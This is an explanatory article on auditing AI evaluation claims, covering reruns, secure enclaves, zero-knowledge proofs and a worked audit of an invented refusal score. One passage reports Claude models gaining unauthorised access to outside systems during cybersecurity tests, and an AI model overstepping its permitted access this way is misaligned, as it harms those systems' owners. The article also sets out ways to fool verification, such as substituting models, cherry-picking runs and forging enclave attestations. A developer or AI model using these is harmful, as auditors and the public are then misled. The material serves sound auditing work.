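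Deleting candid messages by default carries its own risk. Google's internal chats used to disappear after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after its duty to preserve evidence had begun. In a case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats. He told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

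A company can protect candour better by limiting who reads a note than by destroying it. US law takes a similar approach to cockpit voice recorders, which capture pilots' private remarks. Accident investigators can listen to the recordings and release relevant parts of a transcript, but they can't publish the audio.

An AI developer could keep evaluation logs, approvals and formal objections for the full retention period, and informal discussion for a shorter period set in advance. If the engineer's remark about the safeguard influences a release decision, the remark and the reply should go into the permanent record. A legal hold overrides the shorter period, so the developer can't promise staff that their informal notes will be deleted.

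## Proving that a score came from a particular model

A developer can follow every custody rule and still keep a false log. Suppose the invented developer's new model complies with far more than 2.0% of harmful requests. The developer sends the 1,000 requests to an older, more cautious model instead, but enters the new model's weights digest in the record of run 417. It then signs and locks the record and sends the root of its Merkle tree to an auditor. Every signature and digest will match, because they show only what the developer wrote and when, not which model produced the replies.

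An auditor can look for evidence that a score came from a particular model by rerunning the test, having it run on secure hardware, or asking for a mathematical proof.

| Method | What the auditor must trust | Added cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | The auditor's own copy of the model and software | Less than the original run, if the auditor only rechecks logged replies | Usable now, if the developer gives access to the weights |
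| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Perhaps five times on a suitable GPU, far more on an ordinary processor | Cloud companies sell the hardware, but few hosted models run on it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Dozens of times the original computation | Research systems |

### Why the same model gives different answers

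The most direct check is to rerun the test with the same weights, prompts and settings, but the replies may differ from the log even if the developer was honest.

Sampling can make a rerun give a different answer. Run 417 used a temperature of 1.0, so the program picked each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and a rerun with the same seed repeats them. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Even so, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times at this setting.

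Rounding causes the remaining differences. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits in most calculations, but they do billions of additions for each reply.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies batching as the main reason the order of the additions changes. A server handles several users' requests together, and the chip may divide up its sums differently for 30 requests than for three, so a reply can depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be different too. Many engineers blame parallel processors that finish at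 unpredictable times, but the lab found that this hardly matters when a language model generates text.

### Making runs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions. All 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical output, with an overhead of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes operations that have the same property and slow text generation only negligibly. *Vosti* (2026) reports that several production systems now have modes that give repeatable output, and presents an engine whose developers formally verified its repeatability under stated assumptions.

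Some operations still slow down a great deal. *CoRun* (2026) measured a batch-independent matrix multiplication that took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard one. CoRun and *BlockLock* (2026) therefore keep the standard operations and hold the batch shape constant. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, rechecks it in batches of a fixed shape, and redoes any tokens that differ. These slowdowns matter to a company serving millions of users, but an evaluation team can usually accept a run that takes a third longer.

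Repeating a run exactly also requires the same equipment. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each give the same answer every time and still give different answers from each other. The run's record should therefore include the serving software, the seed, the type and number of chips, and whether a repeatable mode was on.

### Setting a tolerance before the rerun

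An auditor who can't reproduce the developer's equipment needs a tolerance and, as with a pass mark, should fix it before seeing any results.

Comparing total scores is a weak check. If a model complies with 2% of requests on average, two honest runs of 1,000 requests with different seeds could easily differ by 12 compliant replies. A rerun with 31 compliant replies would therefore not contradict a log with 20, even though the rerun's 3.1% rate is above the developer's 2.5% limit.

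Comparing individual tokens is much stricter. In Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method, the auditor feeds each prompt and logged reply through a trusted copy of the model. With the developer's seed, the auditor can work out which token that copy would have produced at each position. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where they differ, a score measures how much higher the trusted copy rated its own token than the logged one, so a near tie adds little. The auditor then averages the scores over many tokens.

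The threshold comes from honest runs:

1. Run the model on trusted machines of every type the developer was allowed to use, and score the replies.
2. Choose a threshold that few honest batches exceed, for example 1%.
3. Check that the threshold catches deliberate changes, such as a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight.
4. Enter the threshold in the run register, and only then score the developer's log.

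In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The test becomes less sensitive when it has to allow for more types of hardware. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, replies from honest runs on two types of NVIDIA GPU varied enough that it became hard to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead measures how far a run strays from an idealised calculation at full precision. Rounding errors in honest runs should give a stable, predictable spread of distances, and a substituted model should fall outside it.

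Rechecking a reply is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel. The auditor can also check only a random sample. If the developer had replaced 30 of the 1,000 replies with invented refusals, a sample of 100 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

The developer must not choose the seed, because it could then try 50 seeds and log only the run with the fewest harmful replies. The run register can prevent this by generating the seed when it issues the run number.

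Other checks don't need a shared seed and instead compare fingerprints of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Karvonen and colleagues' version can detect a copy of the model quantized to 4 bits from two tokens. But they warn that such fingerprints show only that a model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest developer could write 1,000 refusals by hand, run the model over them and submit perfect fingerprints.

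The greatest obstacle to rerunning a test is that the auditor needs access to the model's weights. The auditor could do the work at the developer's office. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss how governments could check each other's AI training. They consider rerunning part of that training in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order".

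### Running the test on secure hardware

Secure hardware lets the developer keep its weights secret while the auditor keeps the questions secret. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is running. The chip computes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a key that is meant never to leave the chip. Anyone can compare this digest with the published software's digest.

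Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI safety tests like this:

1. If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and signs the digests of both versions, which shows that one came from the other.
2. A fresh enclave starts for the audit, creates an encryption key and signs it. The developer and the auditor check the signature before they send anything.
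3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model's code or the test program from interfering with the rest of the system, and computes a single overall score.
5. The enclave publishes the score in a public log with an attestation that ties it to the digests of the model, test program and questions. Then it shuts down.
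6. When the public uses the model, another enclave loads it and stops if its digest differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, reply and audit score.

The invented developer couldn't have passed off the older model's replies under this system, because the attestation would have contained the older model's digest.

Anyone building the system should change two details. According to the paper's text, the attestation covers the score, but in the pseudocode the signature covers only the digests of the model and the test, and the score is published separately. The signed data should include the score, because otherwise somebody could replace it. The enclave also releases only the overall score, so nobody can later look for replies that the grader misjudged. It could save an encrypted log of the replies and sign that log's digest too. *Making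 AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a similar signed bundle for each grant application, linking the submission, model, scoring rules and output.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They tested a 4-bit compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering multiple-choice knowledge, news summarisation and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same tests on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and on a GPU with an uncompressed model.

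| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. If the invented developer's 1,000 replies averaged 300 tokens, generating them in this enclave would take about 45 hours and cost $17.40. The GPU would take 25 minutes and cost 36 cents, so the delay is a bigger problem than the added cost.

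The scores also show a weakness of compressing the model first. The attestation proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An attested score of 51.4% is a result for the compressed model, and a developer shouldn't publish it as a result for the original.

Some newer GPUs can also run enclaves, which should remove much of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected a suitable GPU to reduce it to as little as fivefold. When they wrote, an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, so a model too large for one GPU would still have needed compressing.

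### Attacks on enclaves

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Schnabl and colleagues cite several enclave attacks published between 2021 and 2025. One of them, BadRAM, uses an altered memory module to make two addresses refer to the same physical memory, which lets an attacker bypass the enclave's protection. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, in an attack called TEE.fail. Someone with such a key can sign attestations for tests that never took place.

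BadRAM and TEE.fail generally require physical access to the machine, which an AI developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. The auditor should therefore ask for a machine in a neutral company's data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to break every system, but a thief could steal the model's weights or the test questions by breaking only one.

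### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can publish a commitment to its model's weights, run the model and compute a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced the output. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights or relying on a chip maker.

Checking is fast because random tests can expose false arithmetic without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, W and X, gives a third table, Y. After the developer has committed to Y, the verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares Y × r with W × (X × r). If Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. Proof systems use related random checks for the whole model, and hide the numbers so that the verifier learns nothing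 about W.

In 2024, South and colleagues proposed attaching such proofs to evaluation results so that readers could check a score without access to the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls their paper foundational. At the time, the method was far too slow for large models. Even zkLLM, a system built for language models, needed 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Some such systems are still slow. In tests reported in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), DeepProve took 270 seconds for 64 tokens from a model with only 270 million parameters.

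Anthropic's FlashProve has since generated proofs for one of the largest models so far, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Sable* (2026) gives FlashProve's proving time as 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, or about 9.5 milliseconds per token on one H100 GPU. The equivalent figure for zkLLM was 30.2 picoseconds, but zkLLM ran on an older chip. If the invented developer's model were the same size as Maverick, and each request and reply totaled 400 tokens, proving the whole run would take about an hour, not counting setup or the grader.

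Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an efficient server needs to process the same text. That delay would be hard to justify for every chatbot reply, but it is more practical for an evaluation because the run happens once and the proof can be computed overnight.

A more serious problem for evaluators is that most proof systems need whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a converted copy of the model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) compared such a copy with the original at 334,705 positions in a text, and the two produced the same next token about 85% of the time. A developer could avoid this mismatch by running the evaluation on the converted copy, but would then have to release that copy as well or show separately that it behaves like the original.

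### Proving only part of a run

Developers can save time by proving only a randomly chosen part of the computation. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved five of them in 21 minutes. These were the first chunk, the last, and three chosen at random from the other 161, so a single false chunk in the middle had only a 1.9% chance of being checked. The random choice has to come from outside the developer's control, because a developer that could predict it could retry until the false chunk wasn't chosen. Lim and Yong's prototype also doesn't hide the model's weights.

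Song's own system avoids the converted copy by checking random parts of the calculation the server actually ran. But its default settings would accept a reply even if the provider had skipped just under half of the computation or substituted just under half of the tokens. Those limits suit a customer who suspects that the provider is using a cheaper model, but they are too loose for a refusal test, where the first few words often decide the outcome. A developer could insert "I'm sorry, but" at the start of what would have been a harmful reply, let the model continue, and stay well below the limit. Lowering both limits to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and still leaves room for a few inserted words in a long reply.

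Even a complete proof covers only the runs the developer chooses to prove. It also can't show that the grader's verdicts were right, although an auditor who receives the model's replies can grade them again.

### Checking the model that the public uses

A developer could pass an honest test and then serve a different model. Song lists ways that providers can save money without telling customers, such as using smaller or compressed models, shortening reasoning and reusing cached answers. Some differences are accidental, such as a bug at Anthropic, mentioned by Karvonen and colleagues, that reduced the quality of replies for weeks before anybody noticed. They also cite tests of companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's.

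If both the test and the public service run in enclaves, anyone can compare the two digests. If the weights are public, a customer can send prompts at a temperature of 0 and check the replies with a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues ran this check on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

An outsider checking a closed model can compare only text. The Stability Monitor described earlier compares a service's answers with its own past answers, while Model Equality Testing, developed by Gao and colleagues, compares them with a reference model's. The tester collects many replies to the same prompts from both and measures how much the two sets differ, then shuffles the replies between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

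With about ten replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%, so it often misses a change. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, 11 gave results that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate. At 5%, someone who checks 20 services running unaltered models should expect about one false alarm, so they should repeat the test before accusing any provider.

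Zhu and colleagues' Rank-based Uniformity Test needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The tester generates about 100 replies with a local reference model, then ranks the service's reply among them by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test requires the reference model's token probabilities, so an outsider usually can't use it on a closed model.

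Gao and colleagues' method needs only text, so an auditor can use it without holding the weights. During the audit, the auditor should collect about ten replies from the tested model to each of a few dozen ordinary prompts. After the release, the auditor sends the same prompts to the public service, with the same system prompt and settings, and compares the replies. The auditor should keep the prompts secret and send them from ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognised them could answer them with the tested model while serving everyone else a cheaper one.

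### What vendors offer

Few customers can get a signed test result from a vendor. Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, found that AWS, OpenAI and Google all offered tools for evaluating models, but none cryptographically signed the results. The survey relied on documentation from 22 May, so a vendor may have added signatures since. OpenAI had planned to close its evaluation platform on 30 November. A customer should ask how to verify a result's signature, and treat the result as unsigned if the vendor can't explain.

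Signing a result isn't technically difficult. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their servers can recognise it later. But relying on a signed score would still require trusting the vendor, which could sign a score from the wrong model.

Attestation from an enclave would be stronger evidence. Google and AWS already rent out enclaves, but Ansari's survey found that neither company offered them through its service for hosted models. Ansari also found no documentation from Anthropic or OpenAI of a service that runs hosted models in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites a technical design that Anthropic has published, though not a service that customers can use. The same paper describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets the public check which model and system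 prompt it approves, but Ansari's survey did not cover Azure.

Ansari estimates that vendors could add enclaves to their hosted models within two or three years, and that zero-knowledge proofs need another five to ten years of research. The second estimate seems too long for evaluation runs, given FlashProve's speed. A developer that runs its own models can already turn on a repeatable mode and log its seeds, which would let an auditor with access to the weights recheck any reply.

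## Auditing an evaluation claim

Vendors rarely sign test results and hardly anyone publishes a proof, so an auditor usually has to judge a score from the developer's records. In our invented example, the outside auditor J. Lindqvist received the record of run 417 in September 2026 and can check the developer's 2.0% claim in seven steps.

| Step | What Lindqvist does | Finding that should stop the audit |
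|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate | Writes down the exact system version, requests, attempts and grader behind the number | The developer can't say which system version or test the number describes |
| 2. Trace back | Follows the 2.0% to the 1,000 replies and verdicts | Replies are missing, or the record's digest differs from the one sent to the auditor on the day of the run |
| 3. Trace forward | Follows registered runs to the announcement | A run number has no record and no explanation |
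| 4. Match versions | Compares the tested system with the released one | The two differ, and nobody has measured the effect |
| 5. Recompute | Recounts the verdicts and reads the replies again | The recount isn't 20, or a second reading finds more than 25 harmful replies |
| 6. Rerun | Repeats part of the test | The result falls outside a tolerance that the auditor set beforehand |
| 7. Grade | Gives each version of the claim its own conclusion | None |

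Stopping means the auditor ends work on the claim as worded and reports the reason. The auditor can often continue with a narrower claim.

### Restating the claim

Lindqvist restates the announcement in more detail: "On 9 March 2026, the weights with digest 9f2c…e41a, running with system prompt 12 and input filter 3.1, complied with 20 of the 1,000 requests in dataset version 4, at one attempt each, according to grader instructions version 7." Most of the published results that Reuel and colleagues examined could not be restated this way, because they leave out basic settings.

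Readers will probably also take the announcement as a statement about harmful requests in general. The 95% interval for 20 in 1,000 is about 1.3% to 3.1%, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result. This interval assumes that the requests are a random sample of the harmful requests that matter, which is seldom quite true.

The developer had promised to release no model above 2.5%. The score of 2.0% meets that promise if it concerns the test score. If the promise concerns the model's true rate, we can't tell from run 417 whether the developer kept it, because 2.5% lies inside the interval. At a score of 2.0%, the test would need about 3,750 requests to bring the top of the interval below 2.5%.

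A claim can be accurate and still leave out the uncertainty behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the evaluation organisation, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An auditor who checked only that 1.97 is less than 2 would have passed the public claim, but trying to restate the claim with its uncertainty would have led them to ask for the private wording.

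### Tracing the number back to the replies

Lindqvist computes the digest of the record and compares it with the one the developer sent out on the day of the run. The record and its correction together give 20. Lindqvist reads the corrected reply, item 638, and agrees that it is a refusal.

If the replies were missing, the audit of the 2.0% figure would end here with a finding of "unsupported". With only a spreadsheet of the 1,000 verdicts, Lindqvist could check the addition, but not whether any verdict was right.

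### Tracing the runs forward to the announcement

Financial auditors trace sales in the accounts back to delivery notes to find sales that never happened, and they trace delivery notes to the accounts to find sales the company left out. In an evaluation audit, the run register takes the place of the delivery notes.

Lindqvist takes every registered run of the refusal test, along with a random sample of other runs in case somebody registered a refusal test under another name. If one run in ten had a missing or faulty record, a sample of 30 would include at least one such run about 96% of the time.

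The register lists four runs of the test. Runs 414 and 415 used input filter 3.0 and produced 46 and 31 compliant replies. Run 416 used filter 3.1 and crashed after 212 replies, five of them compliant. Run 417 also used filter 3.1 and produced the published score of 2.0%. The developer can fairly leave runs 414 and 415 out of that score because they tested an earlier version of the system. It should still disclose them, because engineers who had seen those 77 harmful replies may have adjusted the filter to the specific requests in the test.

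If the records had shown no change between the runs, Lindqvist would have looked for an unrecorded one. By a standard chi-squared test, three runs of an unchanged system would give results as far apart as 46, 31 and 20 only about once in 230 tries.

A harder case is a genuine log that the developer picked from many. Suppose the model's true compliance rate is 3.0% and the developer runs the 1,000-request test 20 times, with new requests each time. The number of compliant replies per run will average 30, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.4. The lowest of 20 results is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer can expect its best run to have about 30 − 1.87 × 5.4, or 20, compliant replies, a rate of 2.0%. The lowest of five runs would average 2.4%, and the lowest of 100, 1.7%.

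That one log would pass every check, so the auditor could find the problem only from the other 19. Together, the 20 runs would contain about 600 compliant replies in 20,000. The 95% interval would be about 2.8% to 3.2%, entirely above the developer's limit. If the register is incomplete, the auditor can ask for one new run, which should produce 30 compliant replies on average.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

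Companies have selected among results in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models run by the company LMArena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) explains that users send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. The site turns these votes into scores much like chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

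*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test several models privately on the site and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when its variants were identical or nearly so. In the most extreme case the paper found, a provider had tested 27 private variants before a release. The paper's original version identified the provider as Meta and the release as Llama 4.

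Part of such a gain can be real. If ten variants differ in quality, the highest scorer is probably one of the better ones, and the company has good reason to release it. But luck has usually raised its score too, so the ranking should use only votes cast after the company made its choice.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now called Arena) thanked the researchers for their feedback and promised improvements, but disputed some of their factual claims. It said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%, and that it was working with the researchers to amend the paper. That correction matters for whether the site favours companies with closed models, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of several scores.

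### Incidents that a search missed

Records can also be left out of a claim by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff gathering records to share with METR found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

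Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

No digest would have revealed the mistake in the July count. Before relying on any search, an auditor should therefore ask for a list of every place where a developer's tests save transcripts and reconcile the files received with it.

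### Matching the tested version to the released one

Lindqvist compares the digest of the weights in run 417 with the digest the developer recorded at release. The digests match, as do the versions of the system prompt and the filter. But in July 2026 the developer replaced filter 3.1 with a looser filter, 3.2. The 2.0% therefore applies to the product customers received in May, and nobody has tested the version they use now.

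With Llama 4 Maverick, the evaluated version differed from the downloadable one from the start. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the tested model to appeal to human voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the replies. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and a senior manager denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different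 benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit". Comparing the digests of the two versions would have shown on the first day that they differed.

The gap between two reported scores for OpenAI's o3 is harder to trace to one cause. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model plan and use tools), allowed more computing time, or tested on a different set of problems. One version of the test had 180 problems and a later one had 290.

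The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 on visual puzzles in December, said the released versions were smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing time. Both scores may therefore have been correct, but people who took the 25% as a forecast of what they would be able to use were misled.

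Settings alone can produce a gap this large. In January 2025, the researcher Alejandro Cuadron reported that OpenAI's o1 model had solved 30% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, whereas OpenAI had published a score of 48.9%. Reiter (2025) thought OpenAI's choices might be justified but that they made comparison with other systems meaningless. If a record had separate fields for the model, scaffold and problem set, an auditor could at least see which of them to vary first.

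### Recomputing the score and rerunning a sample

Recounting the verdicts takes seconds, but checking whether they are right takes longer and is surprisingly demanding when the rate is low. Suppose Lindqvist reads a random 100 of the 980 refusals and finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, there could still be about 27 misgraded replies among the 980, enough to raise the rate from 2.0% to 4.7%.

Only six more harmful replies would push the model over its limit of 25. If six were wrongly marked as refusals, Lindqvist would need to read nearly 400 of the 980 refusals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading all 980 is simpler and takes about 16 hours at a minute each. A second reader who can't see the grader's verdicts should check at least the doubtful ones.

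If the first sample of 100 had contained three misgraded replies, Lindqvist could have stopped. The 95% interval for 3 in 100 is about 1.0% to 8.5%, or 10 to 83 misgraded replies among the 980 refusals. Even ten would bring the total to 30 harmful replies, or 3.0%.

In this audit, Lindqvist disagrees with two verdicts. In both replies, the model declined the request but then gave part of the information. The total is 20 if partial answers count as refusals and 22 if they don't, so the audit report should give both totals and the counting rule for each.

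For the rerun, Lindqvist first passes 100 of the logged replies through a trusted copy of the model, and all fall within the tolerance set in advance. This is good evidence that the stated weights produced the replies, but it can't show how the system would handle other requests. That is still in doubt because the engineers changed the filter after seeing the first two runs.

Lindqvist therefore has an outside laboratory write 1,000 new requests to the same specification and tests the model on them with filter 3.1. The model complies with 27. The difference between 20 and 27 could easily be due to chance, but the new score of 2.7% is above 2.5%, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.9% to 3.9%.

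### Grading the conclusion

Financial auditors choose among four opinions. A clean opinion means the accounts are fairly stated, a qualified opinion means they are fairly stated except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion means they are materially wrong. Auditors issue a disclaimer when they can't get enough evidence. An audit of an evaluation claim can use the same four outcomes: supported, supported with limits, contradicted, and unsupported.

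| What the developer might claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system in run 417 complied with 20 of these 1,000 requests | Supported | The records, recount and recheck agree, although two verdicts depend on how partial answers count |
| The model complies with about 2.0% of harmful requests | Supported with limits | The interval is 1.3% to 3.1%, and new requests gave 2.7% |
| The model's true rate is 2.5% or lower | Unsupported | Both intervals extend above 2.5% |
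| Today's product complies with about 2.0% | Unsupported | Nobody has tested it with filter 3.2 |

None of these four claims is contradicted. A single overall grade would hide the differences between them, and the developer's marketing staff would probably attach the grade to the broadest claim.

An audit grade should also expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold, and that they lapse automatically when those conditions change. Lindqvist's second grade could carry the condition "valid only with input filter 3.1". It would then not apply to any product sold after July.

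### AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much an auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. The last column of the table applies the levels to the 2.0% claim.

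| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Evidence the 2.0% claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings about a particular system, from an audit of limited length | The record of run 417 and access to the model for a rerun |
| AAL-2 | Findings that depend less on the company's word and take in its wider practices | The full run register, computing bills, records of release decisions, and interviews with the staff who ran and approved the test |
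| AAL-3 | Findings that rest on few untested assumptions | Independent evidence that nobody could have bypassed the register or replaced the model |
| AAL-4 | No material deception by the company | Continuous monitoring, including of the hardware, that would reveal any hidden run |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes AAL-4 as "treaty grade", strong enough to support agreements between countries.

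Lindqvist's audit falls between the first two levels. The auditor saw the register and could rerun the test, but still relied on the developer's word that the register listed every test. Computing bills would reduce that reliance but not remove it, because the developer could have run a test on another company's computers.

No law requires AI companies to buy an audit at any of these levels. Brundage told Kahn that pressure to do so could come from large customers, insurers and investors. Each has a different interest in the 2.0% claim. An insurer, for instance, would care more about the current product than about what happened in March.

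### What METR could conclude from documents

Some reviews examine only the company's own account of its evidence. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of them with varying access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. The section they reviewed covers the risk that a model might work against the people using it.

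A reviewer who has only a document can still check its argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A reviewer can ask whether the claims together support the conclusion, whether any of the limitations would undermine it, and whether the argument leaves out an obvious danger. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

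In a document review, the reviewer can't trace the document's numbers back to logs or learn whether the company ran a test four times and described only one run. In the procedure Lindqvist followed, such a review covers the restatement of the claim and part of the grading. A favourable review supports the conclusion that if the stated evidence is accurate and complete, the risk is low.

A reviewer can also find that a document fails by its own standards. For example, Anthropic argued in an earlier report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. This finding of "unsupported" leaves open whether the risk was very low.

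Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during its review. But if a company can block reviews it dislikes, readers can't tell whether a favourable one is typical, just as they can't when a company chooses which test runs to report. METR's statement resolves this concern for the October review, but the public would not normally learn of a blocked one.

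### The access Anthropic has offered since

The reviewers had started work before Anthropic changed its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

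In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report alone would have given METR much less basis for that second judgement.

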